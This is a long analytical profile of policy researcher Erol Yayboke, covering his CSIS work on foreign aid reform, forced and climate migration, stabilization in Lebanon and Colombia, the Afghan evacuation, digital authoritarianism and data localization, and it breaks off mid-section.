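# Erol Yayboke: his career in development policy, at CSIS and in technology

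## Who is Erol Yayboke, and how did he come to CSIS?

Erol Yayboke is an American policy researcher who managed aid projects in Iraq, Afghanistan, South Sudan and Ethiopia before he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. His work touches on AI policy because he has written about leaders who use digital technology to tighten their control, and in 2025 he argued that the United States should use AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction) to influence audiences abroad.

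### CSIS and its fellows

Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded CSIS at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1987. CSIS says it has more than 275 full-time staff, who work on defence and security, foreign policy, economic security and technology, and global development. They publish research and advise members of Congress and officials. Each CSIS commission has one Republican and one Democratic co-chair. In *Ethics & Accountability*, CSIS explains this rule by claiming that no American policy lasts without support from both parties. Yayboke's first large report at CSIS followed this rule.

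CSIS gets its money from individuals, foundations, companies and governments. Some pay for a particular project, and others give to the general budget or the endowment, according to CSIS's *Our Donors*. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Exxon Mobil and Amazon in the top band, at $250,000 or more, and Google and Microsoft one band lower. Chemonics International, which runs aid projects under contract, gives between $50,000 and $99,999. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* lists the governments of the United States, Japan and South Korea in its top band, along with Taiwan, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the next.

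Many of these donors have a stake in the policies that CSIS studies. Arms makers, for instance, benefit from defence spending, and aid contractors from aid spending. CSIS responds that its scholars are free to reach their own conclusions, that it does not lobby, and that its conflict-of-interest rules apply to affiliates as well as staff. It also publishes its donors' names, so outsiders can check who gave money, but it is harder to tell whether a donation changed anyone's views.

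Yayboke has been both a resident and a non-resident senior fellow at CSIS. Resident senior fellows are employees who do research and turn it into policy proposals, while non-resident senior fellows publish with the think tank but hold a main job elsewhere. Yayboke started as a resident, and CSIS now lists him as a non-resident senior fellow in its Futures Lab, part of the Defense and Security Department. In September 2025 his main job was chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a technology company. In 2008, CSIS's *Affiliated Advisers and Experts (Non-Resident)* described the non-resident role more narrowly, saying that these experts comment on studies in progress, work outside the building and receive no pay from the centre. It is unclear whether the rule on pay still holds.

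### Education and work before CSIS

Most of the public information about Yayboke's early career comes from short biographical notes that he or his employers supplied, which give no dates for his degrees or first jobs. The fullest is *Erol Yayboke*, from CFA Society New York, an association of investment professionals. Yayboke's two degrees are from the University of Texas at Austin, a bachelor of business administration in international business and a master's in public affairs from its LBJ School of Public Affairs.

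He then worked abroad for three organisations. Global Communities is an American nonprofit that runs development and relief programmes. Save the Children is an international charity that works on children's health, schooling and safety and delivers emergency aid. AECOM International Development was the arm of the engineering company AECOM that carried out aid projects for a fee. Its clients included the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American aid agency.

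These jobs took him to Iraq, Afghanistan, South Sudan and the Somali Region of Ethiopia. There is no record of which employer sent him to which country, or of how long each posting lasted. CFA Society New York describes his jobs only as "senior country and project management roles". In an aid organisation, people in such roles are normally responsible for a budget, local staff and meeting a donor's targets, and they often work with local authorities.

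More recent accounts from Save the Children, one of Yayboke's former employers, give some idea of conditions in the field. In the Somali Region, it works with local government to help herding families through failed rains and high food prices, and tries to reach them before the worst of a drought. In South Sudan, it suspended its work in Akobo East and moved its staff out in March 2026, after the army ordered civilians, aid groups and United Nations staff to leave the county (Save the Children, 2026). Yayboke had left the field long before either account, but a project manager in such places has to plan for both drought and evacuation.

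His next known employer was Harvard, where he was a program and research manager with Evidence for Policy Design, a team at the Kennedy School of Government's Center for International Development. *Katy Doyle*, a Harvard Kennedy School profile of the team's former director, describes how the team does research in development economics, trains people and takes its findings to policymakers. Yayboke's title suggests that he ran projects there, perhaps alongside his own research.

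He also served "in several capacities" with Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, according to CFA Society New York, which does not specify his roles or the year. Clinton ran in 2008 and 2016. The society's note seems to list his jobs before CSIS in reverse chronological order, with the campaign first, then Harvard, then the field jobs, which would fit the 2016 campaign. CSIS left the campaign out of its 2021 summary of his career. It may have done so for lack of space, or because it presents itself as bipartisan.

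Descriptions of his work in the field differ slightly. When CSIS promoted him in 2021, Seth Jones, who directed its International Security Program, praised his "field research in fragile states and conflict zones". The career summary in the same announcement, CSIS (2021), lists management posts abroad and a research job at Harvard. He could have done field research later for CSIS, but the available sources document only his experience running projects during his years abroad.

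### Deputy to Daniel Runde

Yayboke had joined CSIS by the summer of 2017, when his name appeared on one of its reports. His first known post was deputy director and senior fellow with two related programmes, the Project on Prosperity and Development and the Project on U.S. Leadership in Development. Daniel Runde directed both at one time or another. The programmes studied how poorer countries grow and how American aid, trade and investment can help. Yayboke's listed interests at the time included foreign assistance, the private sector in developing countries, good governance and economic growth through innovation. They also included migration, forced displacement (the movement of people driven from home by war, persecution or disaster) and stabilization, which is civilian and military work to reduce violence and restore basic government in a conflict area.

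He stayed in the post until early 2021. He was still Runde's deputy on 27 January that year, according to the notes to that day's CSIS podcast, *How Should President Biden Counter Digital Authoritarianism?* (2021), which he hosted in Runde's place.

### The 2017 report on foreign aid

Yayboke's arrival at CSIS can be dated by its report *Reforming and Reorganizing U.S. Foreign Assistance*, which he wrote with Conor Savoy, a fellow on the same team. The report responded to President Trump's executive order of March 2017, which required every federal department to submit a plan for reorganising itself, and to his first budget, which proposed large cuts in foreign aid. Some people in Washington also wanted to fold USAID into the State Department.

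Runde convened a task force in response. Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat from New Hampshire, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, co-chaired it. The members included officials from the Bush and Obama administrations, former ambassadors and retired senior officers of USAID and the State Department. They finished in two months, and nearly 30 people signed the report, as CSIS announced at its launch in July.

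Savoy and Yayboke agreed with the administration that the aid system needed reform, and wrote that earlier governments had lacked the political will to make hard choices. They objected to the order in which the administration was going about it. They argued that a government should settle its national interests first, then a strategy, then an organisation and a budget to fit. If it starts with a cut, it has to fit its strategy to whatever money is left. The possible savings were also smaller than the public supposed, since many Americans believed that aid took a quarter or more of the federal budget, when the true share was at most 1 percent.

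The main argument is that diplomats and aid workers should do separate jobs. Over the previous 20 years, the State Department and USAID had worked side by side in countries at war or just out of it, and many policymakers had come to treat diplomacy and development as one activity. State had taken on more and more aid programmes of its own. Savoy and Yayboke thought this was a mistake because it drew diplomats away from what they do best, such as building alliances and managing crises. They concluded that a stronger USAID should run aid programmes, which take years and require other skills.

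They also argued that private money had not made aid obsolete. Trade and investment in developing countries already far exceeded official aid, and they wanted aid to open the way for more business, including American business. But they thought some tasks may never attract a private investor, such as containing pandemics, reforming courts and law, and dealing with threats that cross borders. Throughout, they defended aid as a matter of American security and prosperity, with a desire to do good as a second motive, which was a sensible approach for a report aimed at an "America first" administration.

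The recommendations follow from this:

- USAID would stay independent, under an administrator who reports to the secretary of state and coordinates all American foreign aid. The administrator would lead the writing of a development strategy to go with the National Security Strategy. USAID would run new aid initiatives unless there was a compelling case against it, and would take over the State Department's F Bureau, the office that coordinates aid budgets.
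- Where several agencies did the same work, the government would look for functions to move to USAID. It would close programmes and missions no longer central to the strategy, provided that all the relevant agencies agreed. It would keep the Development Assistance account, which pays for long-term work, apart from the Economic Support Fund, which serves more immediate foreign policy aims.
- USAID would get better systems for hiring and for buying goods and services. The government would simplify its reports to Congress and tie funds to a strategy for each country.

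The Washington Times (2017) fairly summed up the approach as "fixing the plumbing" rather than making sharp cuts. But if every relevant agency must agree before a programme closes, any one of them can block the closure of its own, so the promised savings depend on agencies volunteering for cuts. The case for independence is stronger, but it rests on a judgement that a critic could reverse. Someone who had watched American diplomats, soldiers and aid workers pursue conflicting goals in Iraq or Afghanistan might want a single chain of command, which a merger would partly provide. Savoy and Yayboke preferred a coordinator with more power and a separate staff.

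Diana Ohlbaum, a non-resident associate of CSIS, joined all the task force's discussions but did not sign the report, which was addressed to the administration, in partnership with Congress. In LobeLog's *Where is the Opening for Aid Reform?*, she raised a more practical doubt about who would act on it. She expected nothing from the secretary of state at the time and thought Congress was the only conceivable audience. She noted that both parties in Congress had supported spending on international affairs and could still work together on aid. USAID kept its independence through Trump's first term. In his second term, the administration dismantled the agency and, in July 2025, moved its remaining work into the State Department, as the task force had advised against doing.

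The report is good evidence of what Yayboke was working on and was willing to sign, but it is hard to tell how much of the argument is his own. He shared the writing with Savoy, and the text had to satisfy nearly 30 signatories and two senators from opposing parties. His director, Runde (2017), also presented the recommendations under his own name in *A new vision for US foreign assistance*, written for readers of Devex, a news site for people who work in aid.

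By May 2021 he had moved to the International Security Program to direct a new Project on Fragility and Mobility. His listed interests still included migration, forced displacement and stabilization. *Erol Yayboke*, a later author's note on Lawfare, omits foreign assistance and the private sector and adds violent extremism, climate change, civil-military cooperation and "disruptive technologies".

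## What did he argue about fragile states and migration?

Between 2018 and 2023, Yayboke argued that the United States pays for the results of war, bad government and disaster abroad when it should spend earlier on the causes. He applied this argument first to displaced people, then to aid to unstable countries, climate change and the fall of Afghanistan.

He did the later part of this work as director of the Project on Fragility and Mobility, which CSIS launched on 17 May 2021. Fragility means a state's or society's limited ability to withstand violence, disaster or political breakdown, and mobility covers both people who choose to move and people who flee. CSIS wanted the project to bring officials from the Defense, State and Treasury departments and USAID together with experts in the field, and to link protecting migrants to American security. Yayboke also co-directed a CSIS initiative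 to teach congressional staff about long-range trends.

CSIS now lists the project as a former program but gives no closing date. The latest dated item on the *Project on Fragility and Mobility* page is an August 2023 commentary on Mozambique by other writers. Much of the work listed there is older than the project. Yayboke wrote the stabilization papers (December 2019 to April 2020) and the climate brief (October 2020) while he was still Runde's deputy.

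### The 2018 report on forced migration

His argument about causes goes back to another bipartisan CSIS task force. Tom Ridge, a Republican and former secretary of homeland security, co-chaired it with Gayle Smith, a Democrat who had run USAID. Yayboke and Milner (2018) wrote up its findings in *Confronting the Global Forced Migration Crisis* after research in seven countries and several American cities.

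Conflict had by then driven almost 66 million people from home, more than 40 million of them within their own countries. Yayboke and Milner projected that the total would reach 180 to 320 million by 2030. They based the lower figure on the trend from 2000 to 2015, and the higher one on a scenario in which conflicts multiply while the United States cuts aid and takes in fewer refugees. Even the lower figure would mean the total nearly tripling in 12 years. The range is too wide to plan by, so the projection is more useful as a warning.

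They traced most of this movement to underdevelopment and poor governance, and complained that donors were treating the symptoms. More than 10 percent of all foreign aid now went on new arrivals in the rich countries themselves. They wanted the United States to lead an alliance that would raise $10 billion a year for ten years to deal with the causes. They also proposed:

- an early-warning system for forced migration, and more USAID missions in the places it starts from
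- better trade terms for countries that host many displaced people, such as Turkey, Bangladesh and Uganda
- schooling and the legal right to work for displaced people, so that they could support themselves and add to the local economy
- a study of whether an algorithm could match displaced people's skills to jobs and countries.

Matthew Reynolds, who represented the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) on the task force, objected to the term "forced migration" in a note at the end of the report. He wrote that most migration is voluntary and that a policy that suits people fleeing a war will rarely suit people who leave for other reasons. Yayboke and Milner had chosen the term because the law leaves so many people out. Bangladesh, for instance, had not signed the 1951 Refugee Convention and did not regard the Rohingya who had fled Myanmar as refugees. Reynolds had good reason to defend the narrow definition,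 because a refugee's legal protection depends on it, but a broad term helps a government plan aid for everyone who has had to leave home.

In the report, Yayboke and Milner urged the United States to consider rejoining talks on a global migration compact, but it voted against the finished text in December 2018. They also wanted to expand the missions of USAID, which the government closed in 2025.

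### Stabilization in Lebanon and Colombia

Yayboke studied whether outside aid can improve the poor governance that may drive people from home. He worked with Melissa Dalton, a defence specialist at CSIS, and their colleagues Hijab Shah and Janina Staguhn. They judged American aid by the government's own standard, the Stabilization Assistance Review of 2018. Under the review, aid should help legitimate local authorities to manage conflict peacefully. The State Department leads, USAID runs the civilian programmes and the Defense Department supports them.

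The team visited Lebanon in late 2019, during mass protests against a political class that many Lebanese saw as corrupt. In CSIS's *Reimagining “Stabilization” in Lebanon*, published that December, Yayboke, Shah and Dalton found American aid poorly matched to the crisis. USAID had committed more than $160 million for the year, mostly to slow programmes in areas such as education, water and sanitation, which it could not easily redirect when the economy began to fail. Washington had also held up $105 million in security aid and then released it without explaining either decision. This unsettled the Lebanese army, which most Lebanese trusted and which had shown protesters more restraint than the police had.

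The protests showed a problem with the idea of stabilisation, since people who want to remove a corrupt government do not want foreigners to stabilise it. Yayboke and his colleagues advised the United States to keep funding the Lebanese army, make long-term aid depend on reform, and bring back the quick, flexible programmes of USAID's Office of Transition Initiatives. They also warned against presenting American policy as a campaign against Iran, because that would help Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed party and militia, discredit the protests.

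Washington did continue to work with the army. By January 2026 the army had gained operational control south of the Litani River for the first time in 40 years, according to American military sources cited in Foreign Policy's *Lebanon Is Disarming Hezbollah* (2026). The warning about Iran has had less effect. Nassar's *Lebanon Is Washington’s Next Win* (2026), for example, presents Lebanon as the first place where the contest between Washington and Tehran will be decided.

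*Colombia at a Stabilization Crossroads*, a March 2020 CSIS paper by Staguhn, Yayboke and Dalton, describes what followed the Colombian government's 2016 peace accord with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army. About 80 percent of the FARC's fighters disarmed, but the state was slow to move into the areas they had held. Drug gangs and the ELN, a smaller guerrilla army, got there first. By the end of 2019, the UN had counted 365 murders of community leaders since the accord.

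They thought Washington focused too much on coca, the plant used to make cocaine. Officials can count the hectares they destroy, which pleases Congress, but farmers will replant if they have no other profitable crop and no road to market. They wanted American aid to follow the development plans that the accord had set up for 170 municipalities, based on what residents asked for. They also called for a land registry, support for local police and prosecutors, and new talks with the ELN. They accepted aerial spraying of coca only in places the state could not reach on the ground.

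Much of what they feared in Colombia has since happened. Illegal armed groups have spread across more than half of the country's municipalities, according to the Atlantic Council's *A renewed security and cooperation agenda for Colombia’s next government* (2026). This supports their diagnosis but is weaker evidence about their remedies. President Gustavo Petro reopened talks with the ELN in 2022 and suspended them in January 2025 after the group launched an offensive. In 2026 voters elected Abelardo de la Espriella. *A path towards sustainable security in Colombia* (Ramsey and Barrero, 2026) attributes the result partly to frustration with Petro's policy of negotiating with armed groups.

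The team set out its general lessons in CSIS's April 2020 paper *Pursuing Effective and Conflict-Aware Stabilization*. American diplomats, soldiers and aid workers in the same embassy had separate budgets, timetables and measures of success. In Colombia, the Defense Department worked closely with the army but hardly coordinated with USAID's local programmes to protect human rights defenders and build courts. The paper recommended giving ambassadors more power over all these efforts and appointing one coordinator for civilian stabilization in each embassy. It also recommended that staff leave their compounds more often and train in how aid can worsen a conflict.

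This fits with Yayboke's 2017 view that diplomats and aid workers should do separate jobs, as long as they plan together. The method has a weakness, though, because the government had never chosen Lebanon or Colombia as places to apply its 2018 principles. The two cases are therefore better evidence that the principles were needed there than that they had failed. Chemonics, the aid contractor, paid for the research, and firms like it stood to gain from some of the advice, such as the call for more flexible aid programmes.

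The authors hoped that the Global Fragility Act of 2019, which required a ten-year strategy for preventing conflict in chosen countries, would put such lessons into practice. But they counted on USAID, which has since closed, to do most of the civilian work.

### Climate migration

In October 2020 CSIS published *A New Framework for U.S. Leadership on Climate Migration*, by Yayboke, Staguhn, the energy analyst Trevor Houser and Tani Salma. It cites an estimate that storms, floods, droughts and fires had displaced 21.5 million people a year over the previous decade, nearly three times as many as conflict had displaced within countries. The paper does not call all of these people climate migrants. Warming makes many disasters more frequent or severe, but it rarely causes one by itself.

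They separated people who can probably go home after a storm or flood from those who probably cannot, because the sea has risen, the heat has become dangerous or the land no longer supports farming. A rise of 2 to 3.3 feet in sea level by 2100 would put the present homes of about 120 million people below high tide. Neither group usually counts as refugees, since the law requires a fear of persecution. The authors proposed a different programme for each:

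| | Temporary displacement | Permanent displacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Storms, floods, droughts, fires | Rising seas, extreme heat, failing farmland |
| **Proposal** | A climate version of Temporary Protected Status | A resettlement programme like the one for refugees |
| **Who could apply** | People abroad as well as those already in the United States | People in the United States or at an American embassy |
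| **Outcome** | A temporary stay | Permanent residence and, in time, citizenship |

An independent panel of scientists and migration experts would decide which events qualified. People who fled a war that climate change had made more likely would get no new programme, because refugee law could already cover them. The authors also wanted deep cuts in emissions, which they considered the most effective step, and a treaty in the Americas to give refugee status to people who had permanently lost their homes to climate change.

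Many experts feared that any attempt to widen refugee law would give hostile governments a chance to weaken it. UNHCR took a similar view and refused to extend its mandate to climate refugees, according to the New Lines Institute's *The Coming Crisis of Climate Displacement*. Because of this danger, Yayboke and his co-authors suggested starting with a regional treaty and ruled out any deal that removed existing protections.

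The brief does not resolve a problem with the panel. Cyclone survivors could apply from abroad if the panel found that warming had worsened the storm, but earthquake survivors who had lost just as much could not. The plan would also exclude most of the people the brief describes, who never cross a border. In January 2025, President Trump moved US policy in the opposite direction by ordering a second withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and suspending refugee resettlement.

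### The Afghan evacuation

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Three days later, Yayboke argued in *The Next Big Refugee Crisis Just Started* (2021) for admitting more Afghans. The article appeared in Defense One, a news site that covers the American military. Some 2.6 million Afghans were already refugees, and about 3 million more had fled within the country. He thought the total could double in a couple of years.

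He wanted faster paperwork for Afghans, more resettlement and a long-term plan in place of yearly appeals. Much of his case rested on security. Pakistan and Turkey were trying to keep Afghans out, and Iran planned to hold them in border camps. He argued that people with no legal way out would turn to smugglers, whose trade he valued at $6.75 billion a year worldwide. The cost of camps and border controls would strain Iran and Pakistan, and new arrivals could set off another populist backlash in Europe. He also thought the United States owed something to Afghans, who were not to blame for the failure of a project that outsiders had imposed on them. He pointed to the Vietnamese who settled in America after 1975 and later owned businesses and held public office.

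His forecast for Europe was less convincing. He wrote that fewer Afghans would probably be able to flee than in the past because borders were closed, but also that Afghans alone could outnumber the million or so people who reached Europe in 2015. The Migration Policy Institute judged movement on that scale unlikely, because smuggling was expensive and Turkey and Greece had strengthened their borders.

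Yayboke found no evidence that refugee flows cause extremism, but he feared that if attackers posing as refugees became more common, the public would turn against all migrants. His worry about a backlash proved justified after a single case in November 2025, when a gunman shot two National Guard members in Washington and police arrested an Afghan who had come to the United States in the 2021 evacuation. Within a day, the administration stopped processing immigration applications from Afghans.

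The evacuation had brought more than 72,000 Afghans to the United States by 2022, according to KIRO 7's *What Is Operation Allies Welcome?*. In November 2021, Yayboke wrote about part of it with two military officers, Matthew Strohmeyer and Michelle Macander, and a CSIS colleague, Grace Hwang. Their Defense One article, *Inside the Data-Driven Operation that Moved Afghan Refugees from Dulles*, follows Brigadier General Mark Weber, who had to move arriving Afghans from Dulles airport, outside Washington, to eight military bases known as "safe havens".

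Weber needed to know how many people were on each flight and how many beds each base had free. If he guessed too low, a base could run out of beds, food and medical care, and people would be stuck waiting at Dulles, while too high a guess would mean aircraft left partly empty. But the State Department, the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the border agency and the army kept separate records, some of them classified, in systems that could not exchange data.

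On the first day, eight airliners with a total of 2,000 seats were on their way to Dulles, and Weber's team had no passenger lists. They eventually made hundreds of calls to bases and transit points around the world and copied the answers into spreadsheets. They had to gather data from 15 agencies and other organisations on four continents. The numbers could still be wrong. One site gave out only figures that its managers had approved, which could be four hours old.

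Meanwhile, military data specialists were combining the records in a commercial cloud system. The software company's engineers had it running after 36 hours of work, at first with data from only a few agencies. Staff had been gathering figures by hand every eight hours, and the new system could update them every three seconds. It also helped the team find a deaf boy who had been separated from his family. By 14 September, Weber had moved 55,655 people without exceeding the capacity of any site.

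Yayboke and his co-authors credited much of this to the software, and urged agencies to buy such tools and agree on how to share data before the next crisis. The software clearly saved work, but Weber's team had stayed within capacity for the first three days using telephones and spreadsheets. The article does not cover who should have access to refugees' data or how long agencies should keep it. Yayboke returned to the risks of such technology in a 2022 report on migration and human rights.

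### Aruba and Curaçao

In a May 2023 CSIS commentary, Yayboke and Ángeles Zúñiga called Aruba and Curaçao, two Dutch islands just off Venezuela's coast, "forgotten frontlines" of the Venezuelan displacement crisis. About 31,000 Venezuelan refugees and migrants lived on the islands at the time, according to UNHCR (2023), and Aruba has only about 107,000 people. UNHCR had raised just 8 percent of the money it needed that year for a group of countries that included both islands.

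Protection was also weak. Amnesty International's *Venezuelan refugees in Aruba must be better protected* (2024) criticised Aruba for having no specific refugee law and for detaining asylum seekers. The estimated number of Venezuelans has since fallen to about 11,500 in Aruba and 6,900 in Curaçao, according to NoticiaCla's *R4V* (2026), but the Aruban figure does not come from a new count.

The islands now face a military risk too. In January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and arrested President Nicolás Maduro. An expert interviewed by Leiden University (2026) afterwards warned that Venezuela might retaliate against the islands if the United States attacked again, because Curaçao hosts a US military base.

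## How did he come to write about digital authoritarianism, and what did he argue?

Yayboke came to the subject in 2020 through two expert meetings at CSIS, while he was still working on aid and migration as Runde's deputy. He argued that democracies were fighting digital authoritarianism one threat at a time, and that they needed to repair their own institutions and offer other countries a better model. In 2021 and 2022 he wrote about national controls on data and about the technology governments use to track migrants.

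### From two meetings to a policy brief

In late spring and early summer 2020, CSIS twice convened a bipartisan group of experts from government and business. The first meeting covered current trends and the second covered future ones. Yayboke wrote up the discussions with Samuel Brannen, who led CSIS's Risk and Foresight Group. According to *Samuel Brannen*, a page on APO, an Australian archive of policy research, Brannen had also written about American alliances and about mass protest, which he saw as a decade-long global trend.

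Yayboke and Brannen's CSIS brief, *Promote and Build*, came out in October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election. They credited Sundar Ramanujam with a "significant contribution". Yayboke gives no personal reason in the brief for taking up the subject. He and Brannen argued that digital authoritarianism kept growing because democracies had no common strategy, even though both American parties and allied governments already understood the danger.

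Yayboke's development project and Brannen's group presented the work in a CSIS webinar, *Promote and Build*, on 16 October 2020. The following January, a week after President Biden took office, the two men discussed on a CSIS podcast how their strategy fitted his priorities. Democracy Digest's *‘Promote and Build’* reported the main points to people who work to promote democracy.

### What counts as digital authoritarianism

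Yayboke and Brannen define digital authoritarianism by who uses the technology and what for. It occurs when leaders with authoritarian tendencies use the internet and related tools to weaken trust in public institutions, increase their control over society or undermine civil liberties. They saw it growing in four overlapping ways:

- Authoritarian states such as China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia were using it more at home.
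- The same states were using it abroad, to watch people and to weaken their adversaries.
- They were selling their tools to like-minded governments, and companies in democracies were selling such tools too.
- Political parties, interest groups and companies inside democracies were copying the methods.

They considered the spread within democracies the most serious of these, because only democracies can stop digital authoritarianism and it was eroding them too. They described populist politicians who build an audience outside the traditional media, then combine disinformation with advertising that uses personal data bought from companies to target particular voters. Some of these politicians also accept help from extremists at home or sympathisers abroad. Once people stop trusting courts, the press and elections, a democracy has few means left to resist.

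Their definition usefully takes purpose into account, so a traffic camera is not authoritarian just because it records people. But deciding which leaders have authoritarian tendencies is a political judgement. The definition also fits their own list poorly, since companies and interest groups are not leaders in the usual sense.

Other researchers started from the practices of surveillance and control. *Digital Threats to Democracy* (2020), published four months earlier by CNAS, another Washington think tank, and its partner Technology for Global Security, treated these practices as common to every type of government. On that view, a police force in a liberal democracy can contribute to the problem whoever is in office. Looking at practices is the better test for deciding whether to sell or buy a particular tool, because the tool will outlast the government that bought it.

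### Resilience and alternatives

The first part of their strategy was to make democracies more resilient, starting with the United States. They wanted American leaders to reject all foreign interference in elections, commit to a peaceful transfer of power and stop praising authoritarians. They asked whether the ruler of Belarus, who had just stolen an election, would listen to an American government that had not promised to accept the result of its own election.

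The second part was to build an alternative that other countries would choose over the Chinese or Russian model. They wanted Washington to invest in American and allied suppliers and use development finance to help them sell abroad, because they thought it was not enough to tell allies to refuse equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. They also asked the next president to declare advancing democracy a national interest within his first 100 days, and to put a senior official at the National Security Council in charge of coordinating the agencies.

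AI is a small part of the brief. Yayboke and Brannen wrote that AI, facial recognition and internet-connected devices made it easier for regimes to watch and control individuals. They recommended investing in algorithms whose decisions people can explain and in machine learning that protects privacy. They also wanted international norms for AI and suggested the UN's principles on business and human rights as a template, but did not specify which uses of AI those norms should forbid.

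They were firmer on surveillance exports, arguing that the United States should restrict sales of sophisticated surveillance tools to unfree countries, and that companies exporting technology with both civilian and military uses should have to report on its effect on human rights. They also wanted to reduce demand, including among police in democracies.

Yayboke and Brannen were wary of banning Chinese companies and apps. They thought a ban on Huawei, TikTok or WeChat might be necessary, but only in response to a specific national security threat. Otherwise, China could cite the ban to justify its own censorship and to promote dividing the global internet into national or regional parts with different rules and limited flows between them. The two wanted to defend principles without singling out companies or nationalities. But they also proposed testing all foreign platforms for their potential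 use in spying, which would treat companies differently by nationality.

They made a similar argument about the "gray zone", the area between ordinary diplomacy and open war where states use tools such as hacking and disinformation. They argued that answering each new tool with a countermeasure would be a race nobody could win. They said democracies should play offence and defence together. By offence they mainly meant building an attractive alternative, but they also endorsed their colleagues' proposals for stronger American cyber capabilities, with more legal authority and money. In 2025 Yayboke went further and proposed using AI agents to influence audiences abroad.

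### The evidence and the Facebook gift

Yayboke and Brannen relied on the two meetings, desk research and their own analysis, and collected no new data. They wrote that the trend was accelerating in virtually every country, but offered no measure of it. They mentioned Estonia and Taiwan as democracies to learn from, but gave no example of a country that had reversed the trend with the kind of strategy they recommended. The brief is therefore good evidence of what a bipartisan group in Washington feared in 2020, but weaker evidence that the strategy would work.

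CSIS disclosed in the brief that Facebook had given it money for research on digital authoritarianism, but did not state the amount. Several of the recommendations would have affected Facebook directly, and some would have been unwelcome to the company. Yayboke and Brannen wanted social media companies to report foreign disinformation to the government, and the Federal Trade Commission to be able to fine companies that failed to deal with bots, automated accounts that spread messages.

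Other parts suited the company better. They suggested a coalition led by the private sector, modelled on one that Facebook had helped found to counter terrorist content. They also warned that regulation could favour large firms, slow growth or harm civil society. The most striking omission concerns targeted advertising, Facebook's main source of income. They called it a powerful political weapon when combined with disinformation, but proposed no limit on it. There is no evidence that the gift caused the omission, but the brief would have been more convincing if they had explained it.

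A more basic challenge came from Katherine Mansted, an Australian security researcher. Yayboke and Brannen described a power that was growing and hard to stop, but Mansted had argued in *Strong Yet Brittle* (May 2020) that authoritarian governments turn to digital control because they are insecure, and that this control leaves them with new weaknesses, of which she listed eight.

One weakness is that frightened officials hide bad news. In Wuhan, local officials suppressed reports of the coronavirus and punished doctors who raised the alarm, so the central government lost time. China's leaders also misread the protests in Hong Kong, thinking they were about the economy and had little public support. Another weakness is dependence on AI systems that can fail suddenly and in ways people struggle to trace. Mansted gave the example of an accident or attack corrupting the records of China's social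 credit system, which rewards and punishes citizens and businesses for their conduct.

Both accounts can be true, because a government may control its people more closely from day to day and still be more exposed to a sudden failure. But Mansted identified a risk that Yayboke and Brannen did not discuss. If a regime believes its survival depends on controlling information, it may treat foreign support for secure communication as an attack and retaliate. Her evidence consists mostly of examples, and she acknowledged that researchers had done little to compare these risks across types of government.

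### What became of three recommendations

Yayboke and Brannen urged the United States and its allies to take an active part in the 2022 election for head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio spectrum, satellite orbits and technical standards. A Chinese national then held the post, and Yayboke and Brannen feared that Chinese proposals at the ITU would fragment the internet.

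The American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat Russia's Rashid Ismailov by 139 votes to 25 (ITU, 2022). In November 2026 member states re-elected her unopposed, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*).

Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, wrote that democracies now control the ITU's leadership and that the open dispute over who governs the internet is fading. She is a former American official who managed part of that dispute. One of the five leaders she lists comes from Bahrain, which is not a democracy, and China also won seats on the ITU's two governing bodies. Still, the result is close to what Yayboke and Brannen wanted. The brief probably contributed little to it, because Russia's candidate ran seven months after the invasion of Ukraine, and Alexander attributes Russia's continued exclusion to the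 war.

Their plans for USAID lasted only a few years. They had wanted the US government to carry out the agency's digital strategy for 2020 to 2024, pay for its Digital Ecosystem Fund and train its field staff to recognise digital repression. They also wanted the government to extend the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership, which USAID ran with the State Department, beyond the Indo-Pacific to every region under threat.

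In January 2025 President Trump paused foreign aid for a review. By March 2026 the government had ended about 6,780 of USAID's 7,510 awards, or 90 percent, according to federal auditors cited in Legis1's *State Department Lacks Data On Decision Process For USAID Programs* (2026). The auditors also found that the State Department lacked written guidance for deciding what to do with the programmes it took over when USAID closed. USAID still exists in law, but nearly all of its 10,000 staff have lost their jobs, and Kenny and Collinson think it is unlikely to return in a similar form (*U.S. Foreign Assistance*, 2026).

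The digital programmes went with the rest:

- The government cut more than $175 million in cybersecurity aid, according to The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* (2025). One $95 million contract had helped Albania, Moldova, Kosovo and other countries train specialists and protect critical infrastructure.
- Work on the Pacific part of the connectivity partnership, which covered 12 countries, broke off before even small tasks were complete. The head of an organisation involved described this in Developing Telecoms' *USAID’s exit leaves a gap in the drive for meaningful connectivity*.
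- USAID cancelled contracts for an AI system that warned of famine and another that detected tuberculosis from the sound of coughs, an employee told Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025).

Some cyber aid survived, including Costa Rica's programme, which The Cipher Brief explained was kept partly because the money came through the State Department's own cyber bureau. The American Security Project's *The Unseen Cost of Dismantling USAID* predicts that countries will now be more likely to accept Chinese systems, because the United States no longer offers a structured alternative. Yayboke and Brannen had feared the same outcome, but their plan gave much of the work to USAID, and the rest could not easily go ahead without it.

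The United States partly adopted the third recommendation, on surveillance exports. In November 2021 the Commerce Department restricted American sales to NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware. In March 2023 the United States and more than 20 other governments endorsed a code of conduct, pledging to use export controls to keep surveillance tools from governments likely to abuse them. The code is voluntary, so it falls short of the firm restrictions and mandatory human rights reports that Yayboke and Brannen proposed.

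### Who controls data?

Yayboke began working on internet fragmentation in 2021, after moving to the International Security Program. He and Lindsey Sheppard, a fellow there, held a workshop in May with officials, scholars and practitioners, and wrote a brief with help from Carolina Ramos. The workshop and brief covered data localization, the practice of requiring companies to store or process certain data inside a country.

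The rules varied in strictness. Russia let companies send data abroad if they kept a copy in Russia. China required companies to store personal and "important" data at home and could review it before it left. India's draft law would have let some sensitive data leave under certain conditions but required "critical" data to stay. Brazil and South Africa were considering rules of their own.

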